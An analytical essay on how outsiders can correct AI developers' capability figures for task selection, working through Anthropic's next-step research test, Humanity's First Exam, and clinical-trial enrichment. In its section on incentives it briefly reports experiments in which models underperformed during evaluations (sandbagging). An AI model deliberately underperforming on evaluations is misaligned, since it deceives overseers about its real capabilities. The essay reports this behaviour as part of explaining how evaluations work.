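# How outsiders should discount AI labs' capability reports when the tasks were selected

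## What a result from chosen tasks can tell an outsider

A capability report is any document in which an AI developer presents evidence of what its models can do. Examples include launch posts for new models, the technical documents released with them, essays about the company's own research and, lately, share prospectuses. Much of the recent evidence concerns whether models can do the AI research needed to build better models. Outsiders can rarely rerun these tests, and the developer has usually chosen the tasks, the grader and which results to publish. A reader who wants to know how good the models are has to account for those choices when interpreting the published number.

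Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how much AI development the company now hands to its own Claude models, includes a typical result from chosen tasks. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, and its best model at the time proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of them. Anthropic warns that this "isn't a like-for-like comparison". At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time. Neither figure is the rate over an ordinary week of research, though a casual reader would probably assume the 64% is.

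The task population is the full set of tasks that a claim covers, such as every research decision at a company in a quarter. The selection rule is the procedure, stated or not, that determined which tasks and results went into the report. A stratum is a group of tasks in the population that share a feature, such as all the moments where the human chose badly. The judge is the person, panel or model that decides whether an output is correct, or better than another. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's work to the human's, so the 64% is a win rate in one stratum. The discount is the gap between the reported figure and the reader's own estimate for the task population, and that estimate can be higher or lower than the reported figure.

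Even a simple percentage depends on what it counts. Anthropic says Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 was more than 80%. In a footnote, it adds that its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures can be right because they cover different code. A headline like Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) ("Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code") omits which code was counted.

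Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that people present benchmark scores as measurements, but a score is evidence from which somebody infers a capability, and the inference needs assumptions. They give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. It can miss most of the sick and still have excellent raw accuracy, because nearly everyone is healthy. What matters is how it performs in the population where doctors will use it. Evaluation researchers call this external validity, meaning how far a result holds outside the test. Internal validity is whether the result is true of the test itself. A capability report can have high internal validity and little external validity.

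### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The readers of these reports include customers, policymakers, rival laboratories and, increasingly, investors. Anthropic's June essay came out as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026). By November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets an earlier version of that prospectus as basing the core business plan on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. A laboratory in that position gains from evidence that the loop is closing. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described the big companies as jumping on a "hype train".

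Safety commitments can give developers the opposite incentive, to report weaker capabilities. Many developers have published frameworks that tie extra precautions to capability thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, explain that crossing such a threshold triggers specific risk management measures, and that holding back a release for more testing can lose a company market share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the risks it tracks. The same test result can therefore help sales and trigger costly precautions. Models can also score below their real ability without the company's involvement. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, a behavior known as sandbagging.

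Laboratories have a motive to publicize the benchmarks that flatter their models, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant sign that major laboratories do this. It estimated each model's capability separately from the benchmarks those laboratories publicize and from the rest. The gaps between the estimates were not much larger than those produced by splitting the benchmarks at random. This is somewhat reassuring about public benchmarks, where anyone can run the tests a laboratory left out. It has little bearing on internal tests, because only the laboratory knows which ones it left out.

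### Where selection enters

Selection can happen before the run, when somebody decides which tasks to use. Jo and Wilson describe benchmark curators as drawing questions from a task space that they define only implicitly, by what they include. The reasons for a choice can be entirely practical, since a test needs tasks that fit in a sandbox and have a checkable answer, but these may be the tasks that suit a model best.

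Selection can happen after the run, when somebody decides which results count. Anthropic reports in an essay that Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The essay includes this example because it is striking, and a reader cannot tell from it how many comparable jobs failed. A lab also selects after the run if it drops failed runs as "technical errors" or publishes the best of several configurations.

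It can also enter at scoring, through the judge. For its figures on coding sessions, Anthropic had a Claude model decide whether Claude had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Scoring faults can raise or lower results, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases of both. Agents in one cybersecurity test found write-ups online containing the exact answers, which inflates scores, while a scoring bug in HCAST, another test of AI agents, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

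Preventing selection at one of these points does not prevent it at the others. A lab that fixes its tasks in advance and publishes every result prevents selection after the run, but if the tasks were unusual, the results still measure performance only on unusual tasks.

### Reweighting

When a reader knows what kinds of task the population contains, and how the model does on each kind, the correction for an unrepresentative mix is a weighted average:

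overall rate = sum over strata of (share of population × rate in stratum)

Suppose a software company faces 1,000 bugs a year, some confined to a single file and the rest spread across several systems. A lab tests its model on 100 of these bugs and publishes the overall result.

| Kind of bug | Share of the year's bugs | Share of the test | Model's fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file | 20% | 80% | 90% |
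| Sprawling | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The laboratory's figure is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Over the year's bugs, the model would fix 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The discount is therefore 36 percentage points, even though nobody misreported anything. If the laboratory had tested only sprawling bugs, perhaps to show how the model performs on hard cases, it would have published 30%, and the reader would need to adjust that figure upward to 42%.

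Now suppose the lab tested only single-file bugs and published 90%. The rate on sprawling bugs could be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 18% and 98%. That range is nearly useless, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower one without further assumptions. It narrows if there is reason to think the model does worse on sprawling bugs than on simple ones. If the missing rate is at most 90%, the range becomes 18% to 90%, and if it is at most 50%, the range is 18% to 58%.

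The right weights depend on whose tasks are in question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 meters should stay off, even though the 5-meter average looks safe. In Gans's model, the spans stand for gaps in what an AI knows, and users spend a larger share of their time in the wide gaps than those gaps' share of the count.

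Survey statisticians call this kind of correction post-stratification, and AI researchers already use it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and found that the rewriting could fail more often at some difficulty levels than others, which risked leaving too many easy questions. To correct for this, the paper sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well a range of models did on them, measured performance within each group, and weighted each group by its share of the original set.

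The method requires the tested tasks in each stratum to resemble the untested ones, which is a demanding condition. If the laboratory chose the easiest of the sprawling bugs, the 30% is too high, and reweighting by bug type will not correct it. The reader also needs the shares and the rates, so what laboratories disclose matters a great deal. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has a question about the rules evaluators used to include and exclude tasks.

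### Regression to the mean

Choosing cases by their results creates a further distortion, which would arise even if all the tasks were alike. Suppose the average mark on a school test is 60, and the ten best pupils average 85. A week later, with no teaching in between, those ten take an equally difficult test and average 75. They haven't become worse at the subject. A mark of 85 reflects ability and also some luck, such as a correct guess or a question that came up in last night's revision, so choosing the top ten selects for both. Their average fell because most of that luck didn't recur.

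The size of the drop depends on how much of the variation in marks is luck. If the two tests have the same average and spread and are linearly related, the expected second mark is the average plus the correlation times the first mark's distance from the average. Here the average is 60, the group scored 25 above it, and the correlation is 0.6, so the expected second mark is 60 + 0.6 × 25 = 75. Similarly, a group of the weakest pupils that averaged 35 on the first test should average about 45 on the second. A tutor who took on that group and taught it nothing would still seem to have raised its marks by ten points. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be closer to the average when measured again.

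Leaderboards of AI models, like the school's list of top pupils, pick out high scores that are partly luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%. By repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the tasks and re-ranking the models each time, the researchers estimated that about 0.9 points of that score was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

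Among closely matched models, the error from sampling noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. The error from a bad mix of strata doesn't shrink at all. The laboratory in the bug example could test 10,000 bugs in the same 80:20 proportions and would still report 78%. On a large benchmark, sampling noise may shift the score by a point or two, while the mix can shift it by tens of points. I expect readers to worry more about the noise, though, because error bars cover it and leave out the mix.

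### Whether, how often, and whether it is improving

How much selection matters depends on what the report claims. If it makes only an existence claim, that a model can do something at least once, then one verified success is enough, however many failures the laboratory did not disclose. Readers should focus on checking that the success was real and that the model did the work. But people tend to infer too much from existence claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, in a discussion of testing, that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about "how reliably it will succeed".

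A rate claim is about how often the model succeeds, so it needs the number of tasks attempted, the strata, and their shares. Outsiders should apply the large discounts to rate claims.

Claims about a trend from one model to the next hold up better, provided that both models face the same tasks under the same judge. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company advises readers to focus on the comparison across models rather than on the 52, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was. That advice is sound, since the inefficiency was the same for every model.

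Holding the tasks fixed still doesn't make a trend representative. Suppose the previous model in the bug example fixed 70% of single-file bugs and, like the new model, 30% of sprawling ones. On the laboratory's mix, the success rate rises from 62% to 78%, a gain of 16 points. On the year's bugs it rises from 38% to 42%, so the laboratory's mix shows the right direction but a gain four times as large. Trends can also mislead when the tasks change over time. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 points in six months, to 76%, and cautions that changing workloads can move such rates in the short term. And if a laboratory builds its test from tasks that the old model failed, regression to the mean favors the new model, because the old one would pass some of them on a second try.

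### Results that would have appeared anyway

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a selected result should change their minds. The odds on a claim after seeing a report equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at some kind of task. A competent model passes a given test 80% of the time and an incompetent one 10% of the time (the numbers are again invented). If the laboratory names one test in advance and the model passes, that result is 8 times as likely with a competent model as with an incompetent one, and the reader's confidence that the model is competent rises from 50% to 89%. Now suppose the laboratory runs ten independent tests in private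 and announces only that the model has passed a test. It could almost certainly make that announcement about a competent model, but it could also make it about an incompetent one 65% of the time. The announcement is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with a competent model, and the reader's confidence rises only to 61%. With fifty private tests, the laboratory would almost certainly have a pass to announce in either case, so the reader learns almost nothing from the announcement.

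Readers lose information because the laboratory reports a pass without saying how many of the ten tests were passes, not because it ran many tests. If it had published all ten results and eight were passes, the ratio would be in the hundreds of thousands.

By the same arithmetic, selection does little to weaken a claim that a model can do something at all. An incompetent model might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Ten hidden attempts would raise that chance only to about one in 100,000, so a single success would still be overwhelming evidence that the model is competent.

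A lab's silence can also be evidence that its model is not competent. If a lab has run its ten tests and would announce any pass, it will stay quiet about a competent model only about once in ten million times. But outsiders seldom know whether the lab ran the tests, and a lab close to one of its own risk thresholds may have a reason not to report a pass.

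## Anthropic's next-step test: moments where the researcher had gone wrong

The 64% win rate comes from a test that Anthropic built from its own researchers' work sessions. Between January and March 2026, these researchers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session it used, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour before eventually getting back on track, for a total of 129 moments. Anthropic showed a Claude model only the work from before the detour and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

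Anthropic tested nine models. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. In a post on X, Anthropic put the rate in 2024 at 22%, presumably the score of Claude 3 Haiku, the only model from that year on its chart. The chart also shows a "practical ceiling", the score of ideal answers written by a model that had seen the entire session. A model without that hindsight could hardly score higher, so the ceiling is a better reference point than 100%.

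Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had made a mistake, but its description implies some further conditions. Every session recovered, so the set leaves out investigations that never recovered from a bad decision. The researchers were working with Claude, so the models were compared with people who had an AI assistant and may have taken the detour on its advice. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's step had led but had to imagine where the model's would have led. This probably counts against a researcher whose step went wrong and in favor of one whose step went right.

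A footnote gives the win rate of about 20% at the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. Anthropic ran that comparison to check the judge. A judge that simply preferred Claude's answers would have preferred them here too, so the low figure is decent evidence against that kind of crude bias. The footnote is even more useful to outsiders because they need a win rate for this second stratum to reweight the 64%.

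### Reweighting the two sets

Call the moments where the researcher was about to go astray weak moments, and the ones where the researcher's move was good strong moments. Let p be the share of weak moments among all the next-step decisions that researchers make, and suppose for now that every other decision is a strong moment. Then:

overall win rate = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

| Share of weak moments (p) | Overall, if the model wins 20% of strong moments | Overall, if it wins 30% |
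|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 42% | 47% |
| 68% | 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 60% | 61% |

Using the published 20%, Mythos Preview would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong in about 68% of their decisions. If they went wrong in 10%, the discount would be 40 percentage points.

The last column is there because Anthropic gives the 20% for "the models", not for Mythos Preview alone. If the figure pools Mythos Preview with older and weaker models, Mythos Preview's rate at strong moments could well be higher. At 30%, it would break even at p ≈ 59%, which is still a high share of bad decisions for a skilled researcher.

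Anthropic hasn't published p. Readers can't infer it from the sizes of the two sets either, because Anthropic decided how many moments of each kind to collect. Pooling all 256 comparisons gives a win rate of about 42%, but only because the two sets are nearly the same size. There is some reason to think p is low, since a session contains many decisions and p could be small even if every session had a detour.

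The formula also assumes that every decision is either weak or strong, but many research decisions must be middling, and neither of Anthropic's sets covers those. If 10% of decisions are weak, 30% are strong and 60% are middling, the weak and strong moments contribute 0.1 × 64% + 0.3 × 20% = 12.4 points to the overall rate. The total could then be anywhere from 12% to 72%, depending on the model's win rate at middling moments. But the researcher's step at a middling moment is better than a detour and worse than a strong move, so the model's win rate there probably lies between 20% and 64%, which would put the overall rate between 24% and 51%.

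On the same assumption, a reader doesn't need to know p. Even if the model did as well at middling moments as at weak ones, it would fall short of 50% overall once strong moments made up 32% of the total. The overall result then depends on whether Anthropic's researchers make a strong move at least a third of the time. That is easy to believe, because Anthropic describes the engineers who build its systems as among the best in the world at that work, but it depends on how strictly Anthropic defined "strong".

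Sampling error also matters, though less than these unknowns. With 129 moments, the 95% interval around 64% runs from roughly 56% to 72%. At 56%, the break-even share of weak moments rises from 68% to 83%, and at 72% it falls to 58%. The 95% interval around the 20% is about 13% to 27%.

### What an equally good model would score

The test set consists of mistakes by Anthropic's researchers, so a model as good as they were should score far above 50%. Opus 4.5's result therefore doesn't show that it had matched them by November 2025.

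Suppose a model and a researcher are equally skilled, and how well one does at a given moment has no bearing on how well the other does. A researcher's step at the 10th percentile is better than 10% of the researcher's steps and, because the two are equally skilled, better than 10% of the model's, so the model beats it 90% of the time. The researcher's worst quarter of steps has an average percentile of 12.5, so the model wins 87.5% of the comparisons there. It wins 12.5% in the best quarter and half across all moments.

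This is regression to the mean again. The researcher's bad steps were partly bad luck, and the model attempts each of them with only ordinary luck. The stricter the selection, the more often an equally good model would win. It would win 95% of comparisons on the researcher's worst tenth of steps and 75% on the worst half. Even 75% is above the top of Mythos Preview's interval.

A mediocre model can also look good on such a set. A model that always proposed a step as good as the researcher's 20th percentile, perhaps by recommending the most routine continuation, would beat the researcher at 80% of the moments in the worst quarter but at only 20% of moments overall. Caution alone can be enough to avoid a detour, so it would help to know what a simple rule like "carry on with the current plan" scores on the 129 moments.

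The two sides' mistakes are surely related, though the calculation so far has treated them as unrelated. Some moments are hard for everyone, for example because the log is misleading or the real cause lies in a part of the system that nobody has looked at. If the researcher went wrong because the moment was hard, the model will tend to go wrong there too, and the comparison becomes closer to a coin toss. The same happens at easy moments, where both sides tend to do well. Shared errors therefore pull the model's win rate toward 50% from both directions.

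Suppose that the quality of the model's steps and of the researcher's steps each follows a bell curve. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, a model as good as the researcher wins about 76% of comparisons in the quarter where the researcher's steps were worst and 24% in the quarter where they were best. For its win rate in the worst quarter to fall to 64%, the correlation would have to be about 0.85. A correlation that high is conceivable between a Claude model and a researcher who was using Claude. But the model should then also win about 36% of comparisons in the best quarter, and Anthropic reports about 20%.

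If the two sides are equally good, and the weak and strong moments come from equally extreme ends of the researcher's record, the two win rates should add up to 100%, because the model loses as much from facing the researcher's best steps as it gains from facing the worst. This assumes that the two sides share errors to the same degree at both ends. A judge that sometimes picks the wrong winner at random doesn't change the sum, because it pulls both rates toward 50% equally. Here the rates add up to 84%, with a sampling error of about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The natural explanation is that the models were worse than the researchers.

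One other possible explanation is that the judge could declare a draw. Anthropic describes the judge as choosing between the model and the human and mentions no draws, but a model will often propose exactly what the researcher did, particularly when the right move is obvious. If such cases counted as "not better", draws in 16% of comparisons would produce a sum of 84% even if the model and the researcher were equally good.

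The selection may also have been lopsided, taking a larger share of the researcher's weak moments than of the strong ones, or the reverse. If the weak moments were the researcher's worst half and the strong ones the best tenth, an equally good model with unrelated errors would win 75% of the weak moments and 5% of the strong ones, for a sum of 80%. If they were instead the worst tenth and the best half, the same model would win 95% and 25%, for a sum of 120%.

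When the bell-curve model is fitted to the published 64% and 20%, the AI model's overall win rate depends heavily on how Anthropic selected the moments. If Anthropic took the worst and best quarters, the AI model wins about 41% of all comparisons, including the middling ones. If it took the worst tenth and the best half, the AI model wins about 33%. If it took the worst half and the best tenth, the AI model wins about 50%. The figures in the 30s and low 40s seem more likely than 50%, because fewer than half of a researcher's decisions probably derail a whole session, and more than one in ten would probably count as "already strong". These estimates are rough, and they use the 20% for Mythos Preview even though it may not be that model's own rate.

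### Using a fixed set to track progress

Anthropic presents the test as a way to measure models' progress, not the 64% as a comparison of human and model judgment. It argues that the 129 moments are realistic and difficult and that the researcher's choice at each one stays the same, so a rising win rate shows that the models are improving. It calls the result an "early signal" that models are getting better at the judgment calls that research depends on.

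This defense is mostly right, since the researcher's handicap is the same for every model. The rise from 22% to 64% is far too large to be noise. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is less certain. If the two scores came from separate samples, the interval around that gain would run from about 1 point to 25. Both models were tested on the same moments, which usually narrows the interval, but a reader would need the results for each moment to calculate by how much.

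One reason the yardstick could still be unreliable is that an earlier Claude took part in the sessions. Anthropic doesn't say which one, but Opus 4.5 is a likely candidate because it came out in November 2025, shortly before the sessions began. If it was Opus 4.5, some of the 129 moments are ones where it had suggested the detour or failed to warn against it. The set would be biased against Opus 4.5 in particular, and a newer model would have an advantage merely by making different mistakes, just as a new drug would in a trial that enrolled only patients a rival drug had failed to help. This may explain part of the 13 points.

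Progress at weak moments may also not carry over to the rest of research. Anthropic gives only one approximate win rate for strong moments and doesn't break it down by model. If that rate stayed at 20% while the weak-moment rate rose from 51% to 64%, and one decision in ten is weak, the overall win rate rose by only 1.3 points. It could even have fallen if, for example, newer models became more cautious, avoiding more detours but also missing more of the bold steps that paid off. The strong-moment rate for each of the nine models would show whether the progress carried over, and Anthropic presumably has those numbers.

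A fixed set of problems also becomes a less reliable test over time. Once researchers have solved the problems, the answers exist in code, notes and messages that a later model may have learned from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026 and lists private datasets among the training material. Nothing in the card indicates that the 129 sessions were included, but Anthropic would have to rule that out before comparing these models' scores with the earlier ones.

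The next-step test would be more useful if Anthropic kept repeating it, but the company seems to have favored other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, includes a rerun of a test in which models train a language model, but lists no rerun of the next-step test. The September card for the 5.1 models doesn't list one either. The June card instead contains worked examples of Mythos 5 falling short of what a competent researcher would have done. Anthropic chose these examples because the model had failed, just as it had chosen the 129 moments because the researchers had gone wrong. It also concluded from daily use that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, which is hard to reconcile with reading the 64% as a general win rate.

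The September card also gives results on CoBench, a test Anthropic had already described in its August 2026 Risk Report, where the selection of problems favors the humans instead of the model. Anthropic places a model at a past date in its systems, with the codebase, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood then, and asks it to find the root cause of a problem. Another model grades the answer against the cause that Anthropic's engineers eventually identified. Since the test includes only problems the engineers solved, their success rate is 100% by construction, and a model can match them but not beat them. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's score as evidence that the model can't. Neither CoBench nor the next-step test measures how often a model would match or beat Anthropic's staff on ordinary work.

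METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has evidence about judgment that does not depend on either selection. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In findings that Anthropic printed in its September card, METR reported that Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two tasks in its collection that required the most judgment, one of which was to do open-ended research and write it up. METR concluded that the model was still below expert level at what people call research judgment or taste. METR ran only a few tasks and relied heavily on information from Anthropic, so this isn't decisive. But both models came out after Mythos Preview, so if they were below expert level, Mythos Preview probably was too.

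METR also found that the models are especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback, and the gap between these tasks and others seems to persist in newer models. In a November summary, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

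### Questions chosen because models had failed them

Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built around a seed question. In May and June 2026, the researchers asked five models each candidate seed four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that anyone could relate to it, and that failing it would be shocking.

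The top five of 18 models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They did worse when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly across repeated tries. By that standard, they passed an average of 85.8% of the four-version families, and the best model passed 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These figures can't be the rates for easy questions in general, because the filter removed most of the questions that models reliably get right. Suppose each of the five models has the same chance of getting a particular question wrong, and each try is independent. The chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 tries is about 2% if the models get the question wrong 0.1% of the time, and about 88% if they get it wrong 10% of the time. The second kind of question is therefore about 44 times as likely to get into the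 exam.

Correcting for task selection raises the score here. If one simple question in ten resembles those in the exam, where a good model scores 97%, and the model scores 99.9% on the other nine, its overall score is 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 99.9% = 99.6%. Its error rate is then about an eighth of what the exam suggests. The one in ten and the 99.9% are invented. To replace them with real values, a reader would need to know how many candidate questions the filter rejected and how models do on those.

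The selection makes sense for Kelly and colleagues' purpose. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how unreliable it can be on simple tasks. Finding weak spots requires looking for them, and one confirmed failure is enough to show that a weak spot exists. The exam is also a reasonable way to compare models, with a reservation like the one about Opus 4.5. A model used to filter the questions is tested on some that it failed, while a newer model is tested only on questions that other models failed.

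The effect of a filter depends on how strict it is. Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert-level questions, used a much stricter one. Its organizers put every question to leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. The filter itself produced these low scores, so they didn't show how often those models could answer expert questions in general. Kelly and colleagues rejected a question only when all 20 answers were right, so models could still score in the high 90s on the remaining questions.

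### How the condition gets lost

Anthropic says plainly, in the same paragraph as the 64%, that it picked the moments deliberately. But a reader can easily come across the number without that caveat, since people can copy the chart without the paragraph. The chart's heading, "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?", doesn't mention detours. The 20% appears only in the footnote.

Anthropic's post on X has the same weakness. The post explains that the sessions were ones where a researcher "took a wrong turn", but the sentence giving the result, that Mythos Preview "improved on humans 64% of the time", reads on its own as a general comparison. Anyone who repeats only that sentence presents a success rate on cases where researchers had gone wrong as a success rate on research in general. The post also leaves out the 20% figure, so readers have nothing to correct the 64% with.

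News coverage of Humanity's First Exam also leaves out how the questions were selected, which here makes the models look worse. The headline of Faisal (2026), *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, continues "and the Best Models Still Fail", and the line beneath it puts the best model's failure rate at nearly 8%. Neither mentions that the seed questions were included because a model had already failed them, or that the 8% is the share of question families on which the best model wasn't consistently right. On a single try, the leading models get only 2% to 4% of the questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, likewise opens by describing a test of whether models can answer simple, everyday questions every time. He also reports that Google DeepMind is offering the public $50,000 in prizes for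 finding more tasks that the leading models fail. Because those tasks will also be selected for model failures, scores on them will need the same upward correction.

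## Clinical trials that choose their patients

Medicine has a much longer history of testing on selected samples. Drug companies often run trials on patients who are more likely than most to show a benefit, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, accepts many of these trials as evidence. *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), the FDA's guidance for industry, calls this practice enrichment, which means choosing patients in advance, by any characteristic, to make a drug's effect easier to detect if it has one.

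Some enrichment only reduces noise. Patients who don't take their pills make it harder to detect a difference between a drug and a placebo. In blood pressure trials that began in the 1960s, the Veterans Administration therefore gave prospective patients placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. Only patients whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row entered the trial.

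Prognostic enrichment means enrolling people at high risk of the event that the drug is meant to prevent. A drug that halves the death rate lowers it from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group but only from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group, and the smaller drop takes far more patients to detect. One trial of enalapril, a heart failure drug, needed only 253 patients because they were so ill that 44% of the placebo group died within six months. Later trials in healthier patients needed 2,000 to 4,000.

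Predictive enrichment means enrolling people who are more likely to respond to the drug. Trastuzumab blocks a receptor called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess. In trials limited to patients with such tumors whose cancer had spread, trastuzumab added about five months to median survival. The FDA estimates the gain across all patients at that stage at less than two months. A trial open to all of them would also have had to be much larger. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, the average effect is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

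### What FDA asks for in return

FDA accepts these enrichment designs mainly because investigators select the patients before randomizing them to drug or placebo. Both groups therefore meet the same criteria, and the difference between them is a fair estimate of the drug's effect in people like those enrolled. Enrichment can also help a drug get approved when it works for only a minority of patients. Trastuzumab can damage the heart, and FDA thinks approval might have been hard to justify if the evidence had shown only the small average gain across all patients.

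In exchange, FDA expects the sponsor, the company behind the trial, to explain in both the protocol and the final report how it selected patients, why, and how this affects the results, though the guidance isn't binding. If only half of the people screened passed the entry test, the sponsor should say so and assess what response to expect in the whole population. FDA also wants to know how accurately a marker such as HER2 identifies the patients who respond. It encourages sponsors to enroll some patients without the marker, unless there is already good reason to think that the drug can't help them.

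Anthropic's 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well serve the same purpose as those marker-negative patients, but the company hasn't published a figure equivalent to the share of people who passed the entry test.

FDA also asks whether doctors could select patients the same way in practice. They can for trastuzumab, because a laboratory test identifies the right patients before treatment. Anthropic identified its 129 detours by looking at how each session turned out, so a researcher couldn't have known during a session when to ask the model. The 64% therefore doesn't measure what a company would gain by consulting the model only when it was needed.

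### Run-in periods

Many trials begin with a run-in period, in which everyone eligible takes the drug or a placebo for some weeks. Investigators then drop the people who skip pills, feel ill or don't improve, and randomize the rest. Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues looked at trials of drugs for chronic diseases in four leading medical journals from 2011 to 2016, and found run-ins in 48 of 262 papers. Those 48 papers covered 42 separate trials, 22 of which gave patients the experimental drug during the run-in. *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects*, a paper on a British statin trial, reports that only 20,536 of the 32,145 people who entered its run-in reached randomization.

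A reader can estimate the benefit for everyone who entered with a method from Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*. They applied it to the Physicians' Health Study, which tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in male doctors. An 18-week run-in removed 33% of the doctors because they weren't taking their pills reliably. Among the rest, those on aspirin had 0.56 times the heart attack risk of those on placebo. Suppose the excluded doctors would have kept skipping their pills and gained nothing, which means a relative risk of 1. Then:

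relative risk for all entrants = (share randomized × relative risk in the trial) + (share excluded × 1)

This gives a relative risk of 0.67 × 0.56 + 0.33 × 1 = 0.71, so the reduction in risk falls from 44% to 29%. The number of people who would have to take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack rises from 541 to 807. The calculation uses ordinary reweighting, with an assumed result for the group that nobody tested. A British study of doctors, which had no run-in, found no significant benefit, with a relative risk of 0.97. That is a smaller effect than even the recalculated one, so the run-in was probably not the only difference between the two studies.

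The correction can also be small. *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* (Desai, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) examined PARADIGM-HF, a trial that compared a newer heart failure drug, sacubitril/valsartan, with enalapril. Patients had to tolerate both drugs in turn before randomization, and 8,442 of the 10,521 who started did, so 19.8% were lost. According to a summary in ReachMD's *Literature*, the newer drug cut the rate of cardiovascular death or hospitalization for heart failure to 0.80 times the rate on enalapril. If the patients who dropped out would have gained nothing, the formula above gives 0.84 for all entrants.

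A drug can harm the people whom the run-in removes, not just fail to help them. A US trial of carvedilol, another heart failure drug, excluded 103 of 1,197 eligible patients during a run-in on the drug, 67 of them because of adverse events, including seven deaths. In the randomized phase, 5.7% of patients on carvedilol stopped treatment because of adverse reactions, compared with 7.8% on placebo, so carvedilol looked easier to tolerate than the placebo. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues counted the nonfatal events from the run-in against carvedilol, its rate of adverse events became 1.83 times the placebo rate. This is the least favorable assumption, since the run-in had no placebo group and some of those patients would have got worse anyway. The survival benefit remained even with the seven deaths included.

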